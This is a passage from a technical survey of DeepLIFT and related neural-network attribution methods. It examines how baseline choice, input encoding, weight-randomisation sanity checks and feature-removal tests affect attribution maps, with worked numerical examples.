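Ivankay and colleagues' framework also lets the user supply the target maps, for example a doctor's outline of a tumour. Training on these maps could teach the network to rely on the tumour, or it could teach the network only to produce the right map while still relying on a label in the corner of the image. A low penalty is consistent with both outcomes, because *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* showed that gradient maps can change while the predictions on natural images stay the same.

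Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that whether an explanation should be more stable than the model depends on its purpose. Suppose a classifier relies partly on background noise, and on different parts of it in different images. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the images is better off with an explanation that leaves the noise out, even if this makes the explanation more stable than the model. An engineer debugging the model needs the explanation to include the noise, because the model's reliance on it is the fault to find.

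## How much the baseline decides

DeepLIFT's users choose the baseline, and a different choice can rearrange the scores for the same input and network. In the min network, moving the baseline by 0.05 gave most of the credit to the other input. Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice critical and say that a good one usually requires knowledge of the field. They suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" and say that it may sometimes be best to compute scores against several baselines. Shrikumar (2018), in *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*, a thread on the method's user forum, gave a more practical rule that the baseline should keep the properties the user doesn't care about, so that it differs from the input only in the properties that matter.

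Shrikumar and colleagues see the baseline as an advantage of DeepLIFT over the plain gradient. But they left open how to compute a good one from data, and few later researchers have taken up the problem. *GANMEX*, which proposes generating baselines with a neural network, describes baseline selection as typically "an afterthought" and says most methods default to an input with the same value everywhere.

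### Features that match the baseline

A feature that matches its baseline value scores zero under both DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, however much the network relies on it, because both methods multiply by the feature's difference from the baseline.

Take a model with two pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

y = x₁ − x₂

The output is 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and 0 for any uniform image. For the input (1, 0), the scores depend entirely on the baseline:

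| Baseline | Score of the white pixel | Score of the black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model is linear, so every method that takes an explicit baseline gives these scores. The scores in each row add up to 1, so the user cannot choose a baseline by checking summation-to-delta.

A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly by the gaps on its left side, so a network that tells them apart has to use those gaps. Yet with a black baseline, the black pixels in the gaps always score zero. This baseline suited Shrikumar and colleagues' own test, which used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another, because erasing only affects white pixels. But the scores wouldn't show someone which pixels to fill in to turn a 3 into an 8.

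Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, found the same problem in photographs. They computed integrated gradients for Inception V4, an image classifier, and the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. They also describe a hypothetical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Zero means "nothing there" in some data, but a blood sugar level of zero is an extreme measurement that would be fatal. With an all-zero baseline, a patient's blood sugar level of zero still gets no credit for the high predicted risk.

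### Two networks with the same predictions

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) showed that a routine preprocessing step can change what a baseline means. They built two networks that give the same output for every image but receive the pixels in different encodings.

A unit in the first layer computes w · x + b. If one adds a fixed vector m to every image and changes the unit's constant from b to b − w · m, the unit's value stays the same:

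w · (x + m) + b − w · m = w · x + b

Everything after the first layer then stays the same too. Kindermans and colleagues trained network 1 on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. For network 2, they copied the weights and adjusted the first layer's constants. They also subtracted 1 from every pixel, so black became −1 and white became 0. They then compared the two networks' maps for the same digits.

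| Method | Maps for the two networks |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Same |
| Guided backpropagation, PatternNet | Same |
| Gradient times input | Different |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, LRP version | Different |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution version | Same |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, and PatternNet searches for the input patterns that activate each unit. Like the gradient, both methods depend on the network's weights and not on how the pixels are encoded. Gradient times input changes with the encoding because it multiplies the gradient by the pixel values.

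Deep Taylor decomposition compares each unit's input with a "root point", which serves as a baseline. The LRP version uses zero. PatternAttribution derives the root point from the covariance between a unit's inputs and its output, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the data. Averaging attributions over noisy copies of the input with SmoothGrad did not remove sensitivity to this shift, since the average changes whenever the underlying method's attributions do.

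The failing methods lack what Kindermans and colleagues call *input invariance*. An explanation should be as sensitive to a change in the input as the model is, so a shift that doesn't affect the model shouldn't affect the explanation.

The shift can vary from pixel to pixel. Adding a checkerboard to every image and adjusting the constants to cancel it made the checkerboard appear in the integrated gradients maps, even with the black baseline. That baseline is defined as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the data, so it can't match a patterned shift.

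They also designed a shift to produce a map of their choice. For a particular digit x and a desired map s, they set

m = s / (gradient at x) − x

pixel by pixel. Gradient times input at x + m then equals s. They used a hand-drawn cat for s and limited m to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, from the LRP version of Deep Taylor decomposition, and from integrated gradients with both baselines. PatternAttribution's map did not change. The predictions did not change either, because the first layer's constants cancelled the drawing before it could affect anything.

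### What the shift does to DeepLIFT

Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, but its rules determine the result. If network 2 receives a baseline r, a unit in its first layer has the value

w · r + b − w · m = w · (r − m) + b

which is the value that the same unit in network 1 has for the baseline r − m. All later units agree as well. The pixels' differences from the baseline also match, because (x + m) − r = x − (r − m). The Linear, Rescale and RevealCancel rules use only weights, unit values and differences. So DeepLIFT's scores for network 2 with baseline r are exactly its scores for network 1 with baseline r − m.

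If the user shifts the baseline together with the data, r − m is the original baseline and nothing changes. If the user leaves the baseline at zero, r − m is 0 − (−1) = 1 for every pixel, which is a white image in network 1's encoding. DeepLIFT then compares the digit with a white image instead of a black one, so the credit shifts between pixels. In the two-pixel model, all of it moves from the white pixel to the black one.

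The cat appears for the same reason. With a zero baseline, network 2 gives the scores that network 1 would give if the user compared the digit with −m, the negative of the pattern that produces the cat. The difference between the digit and −m includes that pattern, so it can show up in the map.

### An error or another question

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the methods are unreliable, since a step that doesn't affect the model changes the explanation. The equivalence above suggests a milder conclusion, because one map shows why the digit scores higher than a black image, and the other shows why it scores higher than a white image. Both can be faithful to the model, so their disagreement doesn't show that either is unreliable.

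*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations for a chaotic flow whose state circles around two lobes. When the baseline is the system's average state, the scores explain why a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions, and they treat the two lobes roughly alike. A second baseline gave noticeably different scores. The paper does not present either baseline as better, because "changing the baseline changes the question being answered".

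Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if a researcher doesn't say which baseline they used, or presents the scores as the one true attribution. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour".

This is right about the mathematics, but Kindermans and colleagues have a point about practice. What Captum's default baseline of zero means depends on the preprocessing:

- Pixels from 0 to 1: zero is black.
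- Pixels from −1 to 0: zero is white.
- Pixels from −1 to 1: zero is mid-grey.
- Pixels with the data set's mean subtracted: zero is the average colour.

Two teams could run the same code with its default settings on equivalent networks without realizing that their baselines mean different things. Anyone would notice a cat in the attribution map of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues point out that a similar distortion would be much harder to notice in audio or text, where a reader can't check the map at a glance.

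Even when a paper states its baseline, the researcher may have tried six and published the most convincing map. Readers also need to know why the researcher chose that baseline, and preferably the choice would be made before the researcher sees any maps.

Input invariance isn't a sufficient test either. A rule that always uses a white image as the baseline passes it, because the values that represent white change with the encoding. A rule that always uses black passes for the same reason, yet the two rules would produce different maps. The test can detect a baseline that doesn't change with the encoding, but it can't show that a baseline suits the question. Kindermans and colleagues concede that normalising the data before computing the scores would have fixed many of their examples, but would not be enough for some other transformations.

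### Baselines for images

Sturmfels and colleagues describe several alternatives to a uniform-colour baseline, each based on a different idea of what it means for a pixel to be missing.

| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform colour | Set every pixel to black, white or the mean | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Move every pixel as far as possible from its actual value | Still contains a lot of information about the image |
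| Blur | Replace each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings | Favours edges and fine texture over smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel at random from the full range | Some pixels match by chance and score close to zero |
| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the actual image | Stays close to the image if the noise is weak |
| Training images | Use other images from the data set | Needs many images to give steady scores |

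Several of these need a further setting, such as the amount of blur. *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen) found that changing the blur radius visibly changes the maps from an attribution method that blurs parts of the image, but it did not test DeepLIFT.

Kakati and Puhan measured how much the choice of baseline matters for their extension of DeepLIFT to VMamba. They computed attribution maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs using eight baselines, and compared each map with the one for a mean-colour baseline. The last column is the number of pixels in the top 10% of both maps, divided by the number in the top 10% of at least one.

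| Baseline | Average output difference | Rank correlation | Shared top pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 8.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.93 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| White | 8.98 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Slight blur (σ = 5 pixels) | 5.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Medium blur (σ = 10) | 7.76 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Strong blur (σ = 20) | 8.53 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 8.95 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Average over four noise images | 8.95 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

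The output differences are almost the same for black, white, mean colour and noise, so these images are about equally empty to the network. They are still not interchangeable as baselines, because the pixel rankings for black and mean colour have almost nothing in common. Slight blur gives a smaller output difference because the network still partly recognises the object, which makes the blurred image a poor stand-in for an absent object. Its map shares the fewest top pixels with the mean-colour map.

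Small shifts between neighbouring pixels may account for part of the disagreement. Two unrelated maps would score about 0.05 in the last column, so even the black baseline highlights many of the same pixels as the mean-colour baseline. The maps still differ enough that the choice of baseline matters to a user.

For comparison, Kakati and Puhan also varied one of their rules, which divides credit among three quantities that the network multiplies together. They tried several versions that all satisfy summation-to-delta, and the rank correlation with their standard maps stayed between 0.83 and nearly 1. These maps used slightly different settings from those in the table, but the gap is large. In this network, the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice among these versions of the rule.

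The choice of baseline can also support opposite conclusions about whether an internal part of the network matters. VMamba scans an image as a sequence and carries information along in a memory. Kakati and Puhan calculated that 30% of the output difference passes through that memory with noise baselines, 10% with mean colour and 56% with strong blur.

The choice of baseline can even change how attribution methods rank. In Kakati and Puhan's removal test on 1,000 other photographs, integrated gradients scored 0.42 with a mean-colour baseline and 2.54 with noise baselines, where higher is better. SmoothGrad scored 1.36, so whether integrated gradients beats it depends on a setting that many users never change. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that removal tests have a similar weakness, because the value that replaces removed inputs can favour particular methods.

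### Shuffled DNA

DNA has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. Four zeros would mean no letter is there, which never happens in real DNA. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* calls the choice of baseline sequence critical for meaningful scores.

Shrikumar and colleagues report sensible results with both of their DNA baselines, the background frequencies and the shuffled copies. In their simulation, the frequency baseline set the four numbers at every position to 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3.

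A single ReLU shows how the two compare. Suppose a unit detects the pattern GATA. It counts how many of the four positions have the right letter and outputs max(0, count − 3), so only a complete match gives an output of 1. The table shows the Rescale scores for a sequence that contains GATA:

| Baseline | G | A | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background frequencies | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
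| One shuffle, with CATC in this place | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Another shuffle, with TCGA in this place | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average of these two shuffles | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Average over very many random sequences | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A single shuffled sequence is a poor baseline because, with these frequencies, its letter matches the actual one at about 26% of positions, and those positions score zero by chance. A biologist could wrongly conclude that half of the binding site doesn't matter. Averaging over many random sequences gives almost exactly the same result as the frequency baseline here, so the practical difference is how many sequences one needs before the scores stabilize.

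In a deep network, the two baselines can produce attributions that differ more. The frequency baseline is an input that is 30% A and 20% C at the same position. No training input looked like this, so the network's hidden units may respond to it oddly. Every shuffled copy, by contrast, is at least a possible DNA sequence.

The two baselines also differ in their overall mix of letters. Shuffling keeps a sequence's own mix, while the frequency baseline has an average one. Suppose a network has learned nothing about binding sites and outputs only the share of letters that are G or C. For a sequence with a share of 80%, each shuffled copy gives the same output, so the output difference is zero and the positive scores of the G's and C's cancel the negative scores of the A's and T's. The frequency baseline has a share of 40%, so the scores add up to 0.4.

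This is an example of Shrikumar's forum rule. A biologist looking for binding sites doesn't care about composition, so a baseline that preserves it is the right choice. But someone checking whether the network has learned a shortcut cares mainly about composition, so the frequency baseline is more informative for them. Many biologists shuffle in a way that also preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs, which removes the effect of those pair frequencies from the comparison too.

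### Averaging over many baselines

DeepSHAP averages scores over several baselines, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with shuffled DNA, and extends this to other kinds of data. *Expected gradients* does the same for integrated gradients, usually with training examples as baselines. The averaged scores add up to the output for the input minus the average output over the baselines. The scores therefore describe how this input differs from a typical one.

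With several baselines, one has to average the scores rather than the baselines. In the min network, averaging the scores for the baselines (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.05) splits the credit fairly evenly between the two inputs. Averaging the baselines first gives (0.025, 0.025), and the Rescale scores at (1.00, 1.01) are then 0.975 and 0, so one input again gets all the credit.

Averaging reduces the blind spot because a feature rarely matches every baseline. But it doesn't always remove it. In a linear model, the average score of a feature is

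wᵢ × (xᵢ − average baseline value of feature i)

so the blind spot moves from zero to the average. A patient with exactly average blood sugar gets a score of zero for it. That is sensible if the question is what makes the patient unusual, but not if a doctor wants to know whether normal blood sugar is keeping the predicted risk low.

Averaging works well where a field has a natural comparison group. *FRInGe* (2026), a paper on integrated gradients, reviews earlier attempts to make the baseline less arbitrary. It cites a case from particle physics in which averaging over background events, or ordinary collisions, gave more meaningful scores than a zero baseline. These baselines suit the task because physicists want to know what distinguishes an interesting event from the background.

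Photographs have no such group. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is probably because the other photographs it uses as baselines differ from the input everywhere, including in the sky and the grass, so the method multiplies the gradients there by a nonzero difference.

Averaging also takes more time. Kakati and Puhan's method took 2.2 seconds per image with one baseline and 8.7 seconds with four run in sequence. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples per image and found that expected gradients still settled more slowly than integrated gradients with a single baseline. Four noise images are probably too few. In Kakati and Puhan's table, averaging raised the rank correlation with the mean-colour map from 0.26 to 0.39, but this doesn't show whether another four noise images would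 give the same map.

### Rules for choosing

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines in removal tests on 1,000 images. They found that training images and uniform noise mostly did best, but they did not declare a winner. The blurred baseline did particularly well when the test also removed pixels by blurring them. Deng and colleagues list an unbiased baseline as one of three principles for a good attribution, and found that methods that follow more of them tend to perform better.

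*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews studies from neuroimaging and earth science in which integrated gradients or DeepSHAP gave different scores for different baselines. It argues for a stricter rule, that a neutral baseline should lie on the model's decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. If the logit is zero at the baseline, the scores add up to the logit of the input, so a positive score means the feature moves the output towards the class and a negative score means the opposite. With a black baseline that the model already assigns to one class, the total also includes the baseline's distance from the boundary.

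The rule excludes many bad baselines but doesn't single out a good one, because a boundary has many points. Suppose the logit is x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the input is (1, 1). The baselines (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all lie on the boundary. With the first, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. The second reverses those scores, and the third gives each feature 0.5. All three sets of scores have the right total and no negative values, but they rank the features differently.

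A cautious user could compute scores for several baselines and trust only the features that score highly with all of them. Those features are good candidates for being important, but this filter can discard every feature. In the two-pixel model, the white pixel scores zero against a white baseline and the black pixel scores zero against a black one, so the filter would discard both, although the output depends on them.

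## Tests that randomise the model

Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't guarantee that an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network, yet its output for a photograph can look much like an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed testing faithfulness by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, computing the map again and comparing the two maps. If they are the same, the map can't be used to find out what the network learned.

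### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The main version of the test starts at the output and works back towards the input, giving one more layer random weights at each step and computing a new map. Another version randomises a single layer and leaves the rest trained. A third trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images, but it can't learn any real connection between images and labels.

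Adebayo and colleagues used a large ImageNet classifier (Inception v3) and smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured the similarity between maps with rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares them patch by patch. SSIM is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had received random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

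They did not run DeepLIFT, but they list it among the methods that approximate gradient times input. Multiplying by the input explains the mixed result, because an image multiplied by random numbers still shows its outline, especially if its background pixels are zero.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier version of this work, reported that trained and random networks produce similar maps. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) showed how much the method of comparison can affect this result. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, and with a black baseline those pixels score zero whatever the weights are. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation of absolute scores. For two random maps of 784 pixels, the correlation exceeds 0.8 when the same half of the pixels are zero in both.

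Sundararajan and Taly compared integrated gradients maps from before and after randomising the output layer. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives two maps with a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the digit, not the trained weights. DeepLIFT with a black reference also gives black pixels a score of zero, so they should be left out of its comparisons too.

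Failing the test shows that a method can't help with questions about the weights it ignores, but passing shows much less. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy.

### Why some methods ignore the later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) ran the test on "modified backpropagation" methods, which pass scores backward through the layers as the gradient does, but use different rules. The methods included DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution and several variants of LRP. They mainly used the networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet photographs.

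DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods whose maps depended on the layers closest to the output. Basic LRP's maps did too, but Sixt and colleagues count it as a gradient method because it equals gradient times input on such networks. PatternAttribution failed this test, although its maps had stayed the same when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values.

Sixt and colleagues also asked each method to explain a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one. The last layer separates the classes, so the two maps should differ. The SSIM between them was very close to 1 for the failing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. For one photograph, an LRP variant gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel", so the map can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

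The reason lies in how the layers combine. At each layer, a method multiplies the scores by a matrix. If v holds the scores at a late layer, the map at the input is

Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v

Deep Taylor decomposition and some LRP variants pass on only positive contributions, so their matrices have no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank one as the number of layers grows. The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are perpendicular.

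In a rank-one matrix, every column is a multiple of a single column c. Multiplying the matrix by any vector v gives a multiple of c, so the later layers can change only the map's scale and sign. Users rescale maps before viewing them, which removes any difference in scale.

The columns converge because each new matrix replaces them with non-negative mixtures of the old ones. The old columns all point into the same quadrant, so their mixtures point in directions between them, and the range of directions keeps narrowing.

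Suppose a network has two input features, and each of its first four layers multiplies the scores passed back through it by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The product of the four matrices has rows (41, 40) and (40, 41). If the later layers send back (1, 0) for a cat and (0, 1) for a dog, the maps are (41, 40) and (40, 41). The first feature gets 51% of the credit for the cat and 49% for the dog, even though the scores from the later layers are completely different.

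Changing one entry to −1 makes the rows (2, −1) and (1, 2). The product then has rows (−7, −24) and (24, −7), and the maps for cat and dog are (−7, 24) and (−24, −7), which are perpendicular. The table shows the cosine of the angle between the two maps, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if perpendicular. The last column uses 0 in place of the −1.

| Layers | Rows (2, 1), (1, 2) | Rows (2, −1), (1, 2) | Rows (2, 0), (1, 2) |
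|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0 | 0.89 |

Real networks can have enough layers for the matrix product to converge. When Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers, the columns of the product became identical up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each unit sees only part of the image.

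The theorem doesn't cover every method that fails. Guided backpropagation uses a different mechanism, setting negative values to zero during the backward pass. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues rely partly on measurements.

### How DeepLIFT escapes

DeepLIFT can give the positive and negative parts of a unit's difference from baseline separate multipliers, m⁺ and m⁻. If a unit x is above its baseline value, it pushes the next units up through positive weights and down through negative ones. Its multiplier is therefore

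m(x) = Σ w · m⁺(y), over positive weights w, + Σ w · m⁻(y), over negative weights w

where y is the unit that each weight leads to. For a unit below its baseline value, m⁺ and m⁻ change places. Credit thus crosses between the positive and the negative side at every negative weight, and the matrices contain negative entries. Under the Rescale rule, m⁺ and m⁻ are equal, so the formula reduces to multiplying by the ordinary weights, as the gradient does.

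Sixt and colleagues tested whether this mixing is responsible by removing it. In their altered DeepLIFT, positive scores pass only through positive weights and negative scores only through negative weights. The positive side then multiplies non-negative matrices. The negative side multiplies matrices with no positive entries, but the product of any two of these is non-negative, so both sides should converge according to the theorem. Both did, and the altered version was among the fastest to converge. The last column of the table shows the same effect on a small scale.

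Negative entries don't always prevent this, however. Multiplying four copies of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) gives a matrix with rows (41, −40) and (−40, 41), and the cosine similarity between those rows is −0.9997. The two maps are nearly opposite, so the later layers control little more than the sign. The theorem explains why other methods fail, but the evidence that DeepLIFT succeeds comes from experiments.

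One of these experiments used a new measure, cosine similarity convergence. Instead of randomising the weights, Sixt and colleagues replaced the scores at a late layer with two different random vectors and passed both back through the trained network. At each earlier layer they computed the cosine of the angle between the results, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

A value near 1 means the method has lost almost all the information passed back from the later layers. With five random vectors for each of the 200 images, all methods except DeepLIFT and basic LRP reached at least 0.99. However, one LRP variant with large negative terms converged less strongly on VGG-16.

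The measure can also show that a method's pass on a randomisation test is misleading. One LRP recipe uses the basic rule in the final dense layers and another rule in the convolutional ones. Its VGG-16 maps change when the weights are random, but the cosine similarity shows that the scores start to converge in the convolutional layers. The later layers can brighten or darken whole regions of the map but can't change which details stand out within a region.

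### Can the maps reveal planted faults?

A randomised network is an extreme case, since its predictions make it obvious that something is wrong. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues deliberately introduced four kinds of fault and checked the attribution maps for signs of them.

| Fault | How they planted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of bamboo | Maps highlighted the background |
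| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Maps for mislabelled images looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels |
| Lost weights | Randomised VGG-16 from the output back | Guided backpropagation and several LRP-like methods ignored the later layers |
| Unfamiliar input | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images | Maps often looked normal, but most pixel rankings were unrelated to the normal ones |

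The paper's results tables cover 15 methods, but DeepLIFT is not one of them. Two of the included methods, gradient times input and integrated gradients, did well on the misleading background. Both had an SSIM of 0.85 with a reference map that attributed the prediction entirely to the background.

But this score hardly separates good methods from bad. The reference used each method's own map of the empty background, so a method could score well just by treating the background the same way with and without the animal. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 and the gradient 0.83, although only the gradient passes the randomisation test.

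Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend selling various dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw the predictions along with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rejected most of the faulty classifiers, but mainly because the predictions were wrong. The classifier that relied on the background was harder to judge. Its median rating was 3 with integrated gradients maps, the same as for the sound classifier. With the other two methods, its median was 2, compared with 4 for the sound classifier. A map can therefore contain evidence of a fault without leading people to reject the model.

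### What can distort the result

The choice of similarity measure also affects how noisy explanations score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random noise gets nearly the best possible score under SSIM, because two unrelated noise patterns have no covariance. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would therefore pass easily, while the bright disc that never changes would fail.

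Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can be used to pass or fail a method, but not to rank the methods that pass. When they blurred the highest-scored patches of 1,000 photographs, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, whereas the order was reversed under randomisation.

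Whether DeepLIFT passes may depend on whether one multiplies by the difference from baseline. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that DeepLIFT's maps for Inception changed under randomisation when they left this factor out. They say that DeepLIFT with the factor has the same problem on images as integrated gradients, but they measured this only for integrated gradients. For that method, including the factor almost doubled the SSIM between the original and randomised maps, while the rank correlation was close to zero with or without it. These findings fit with Sixt and colleagues' results if passing means only that the map changes, not that nothing of the old map remains.

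Randomising from the output layer backwards also limits how much a faithful map can change. If the untouched early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the network can't respond to it, whatever the later weights are. Strong activations tend to stay influential too. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if one group of units is at least five times as active as another of the same size, and its total contribution to a random unit in the next layer is positive, the weaker group's total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time.

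Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising the weights of one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should hardly change here, but it would then score badly on the test. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only features that the early layers respond to, or leaving out the part of the map that comes through skip connections. They also note that randomising from the input upward would remove the strong activations, but do not develop this into a new test.

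The result of the test also depends on the task. In an image of a digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing worth highlighting, so maps from trained and random networks may agree because both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined two ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both. This was true of both guided backpropagation and the gradient, so both methods passed the test. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed on a simple synthetic task when all the weights were random.

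These results don't contradict the theorem. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in all their layers, and a method can respond to the early layers while ignoring the later ones. Sixt and colleagues also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps unchanged even when the early layers were random. The better conclusion is that guided backpropagation depends on part of the network, and that researchers should report which part a randomisation test examined.

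Text gave a different result. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews, the integrated gradients explanations changed with or without the extra factor. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of the scores for those numbers. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so the explanation shows no visible outline of the input.

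### What DeepLIFT's pass establishes

Sixt and colleagues' experiments show that information from the later layers reaches DeepLIFT's maps. This is an advantage over the methods that failed, because someone who asks why the network chose "cat" over "dog" needs a method that can give the two classes different maps. The experiments used image classifiers, mainly two convolutional ones, so the result may not hold for other kinds of network or for software that doesn't handle some of their operations.

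But the test counts any response to the weights in a method's favour, including responses that a user may not want. For example, Rescale scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The test would treat this difference as a good sign, even though it is an error for someone who wants to explain the function.

The test also cannot check how DeepLIFT divides credit among the inputs. Rescale and RevealCancel give different scores for a network that computes the minimum of two numbers, but randomising the weights would almost certainly change both sets of scores, so both rules would pass.

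## Tests that remove the highest-scored features

Removal tests come closer to checking how DeepLIFT divides credit among the inputs, because they compare the scores with the trained model's output. If a feature contributed a lot to the output, deleting it should change the output a lot.

### A removal test step by step

Suppose a model has four features and computes

y = 6 · min(x₁, x₂) + 2x₃ + x₄

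For the input (1.00, 1.01, 1, 1) the output is 9. If the baseline is zero and the programmer built the minimum from a ReLU, the Rescale rule gives the features scores of 6, 0, 2 and 1. RevealCancel gives them 3, 3, 2 and 1. Both sets satisfy summation-to-delta. The test goes as follows:

1. Rank the features by score.
2. Replace the highest-scored feature with a fixed value, here zero, and record the output.
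3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Plot the outputs against the number of deleted features and take the area under the curve. With steps of width 1, this is the sum of the outputs after each deletion.

The deletion test removes features from the highest-scored down and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. A small area is good, because it means the output fell early. The insertion test starts with all features removed and restores them in the same order, so a large area is good.

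| Test | Rule | Order | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Rescale | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 9, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Deletion | RevealCancel | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 9, 3, 3, 1, 0 | 7 |
| Insertion | Rescale | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, 0, 2, 3, 9 | 14 |
| Insertion | RevealCancel | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 0, 6, 8, 9 | 23 |

For the minimum of x₁ and x₂, Rescale does better than RevealCancel on the deletion test because deleting x₁ already brings the minimum to zero, so a ranking that deletes x₂ next wastes a step. RevealCancel does better on the insertion test because restoring the minimum takes both features, which favors a ranking that places them together. The two tests measure different things, and neither shows how to divide the credit between x₁ and x₂.

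Both tests also use only the order of the scores, so RevealCancel would have had the same results if its scores had been 100, 99, 2 and 1.

### Turning one digit into another

Shrikumar and colleagues ran the first removal test of DeepLIFT on a network that classified 99.2% of MNIST digits correctly. They wanted to know which pixels to erase to turn a digit of one class, such as an 8, into a digit of another, such as a 3 or a 6. For each pixel they computed

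score for the original class − score for the target class

and erased pixels from the highest difference down. They stopped at 157 pixels, which is 20% of the image, or earlier if no pixel with a positive difference remained. They then measured how far the log-odds (here, the difference between the two classes' logits) had moved towards the target class.

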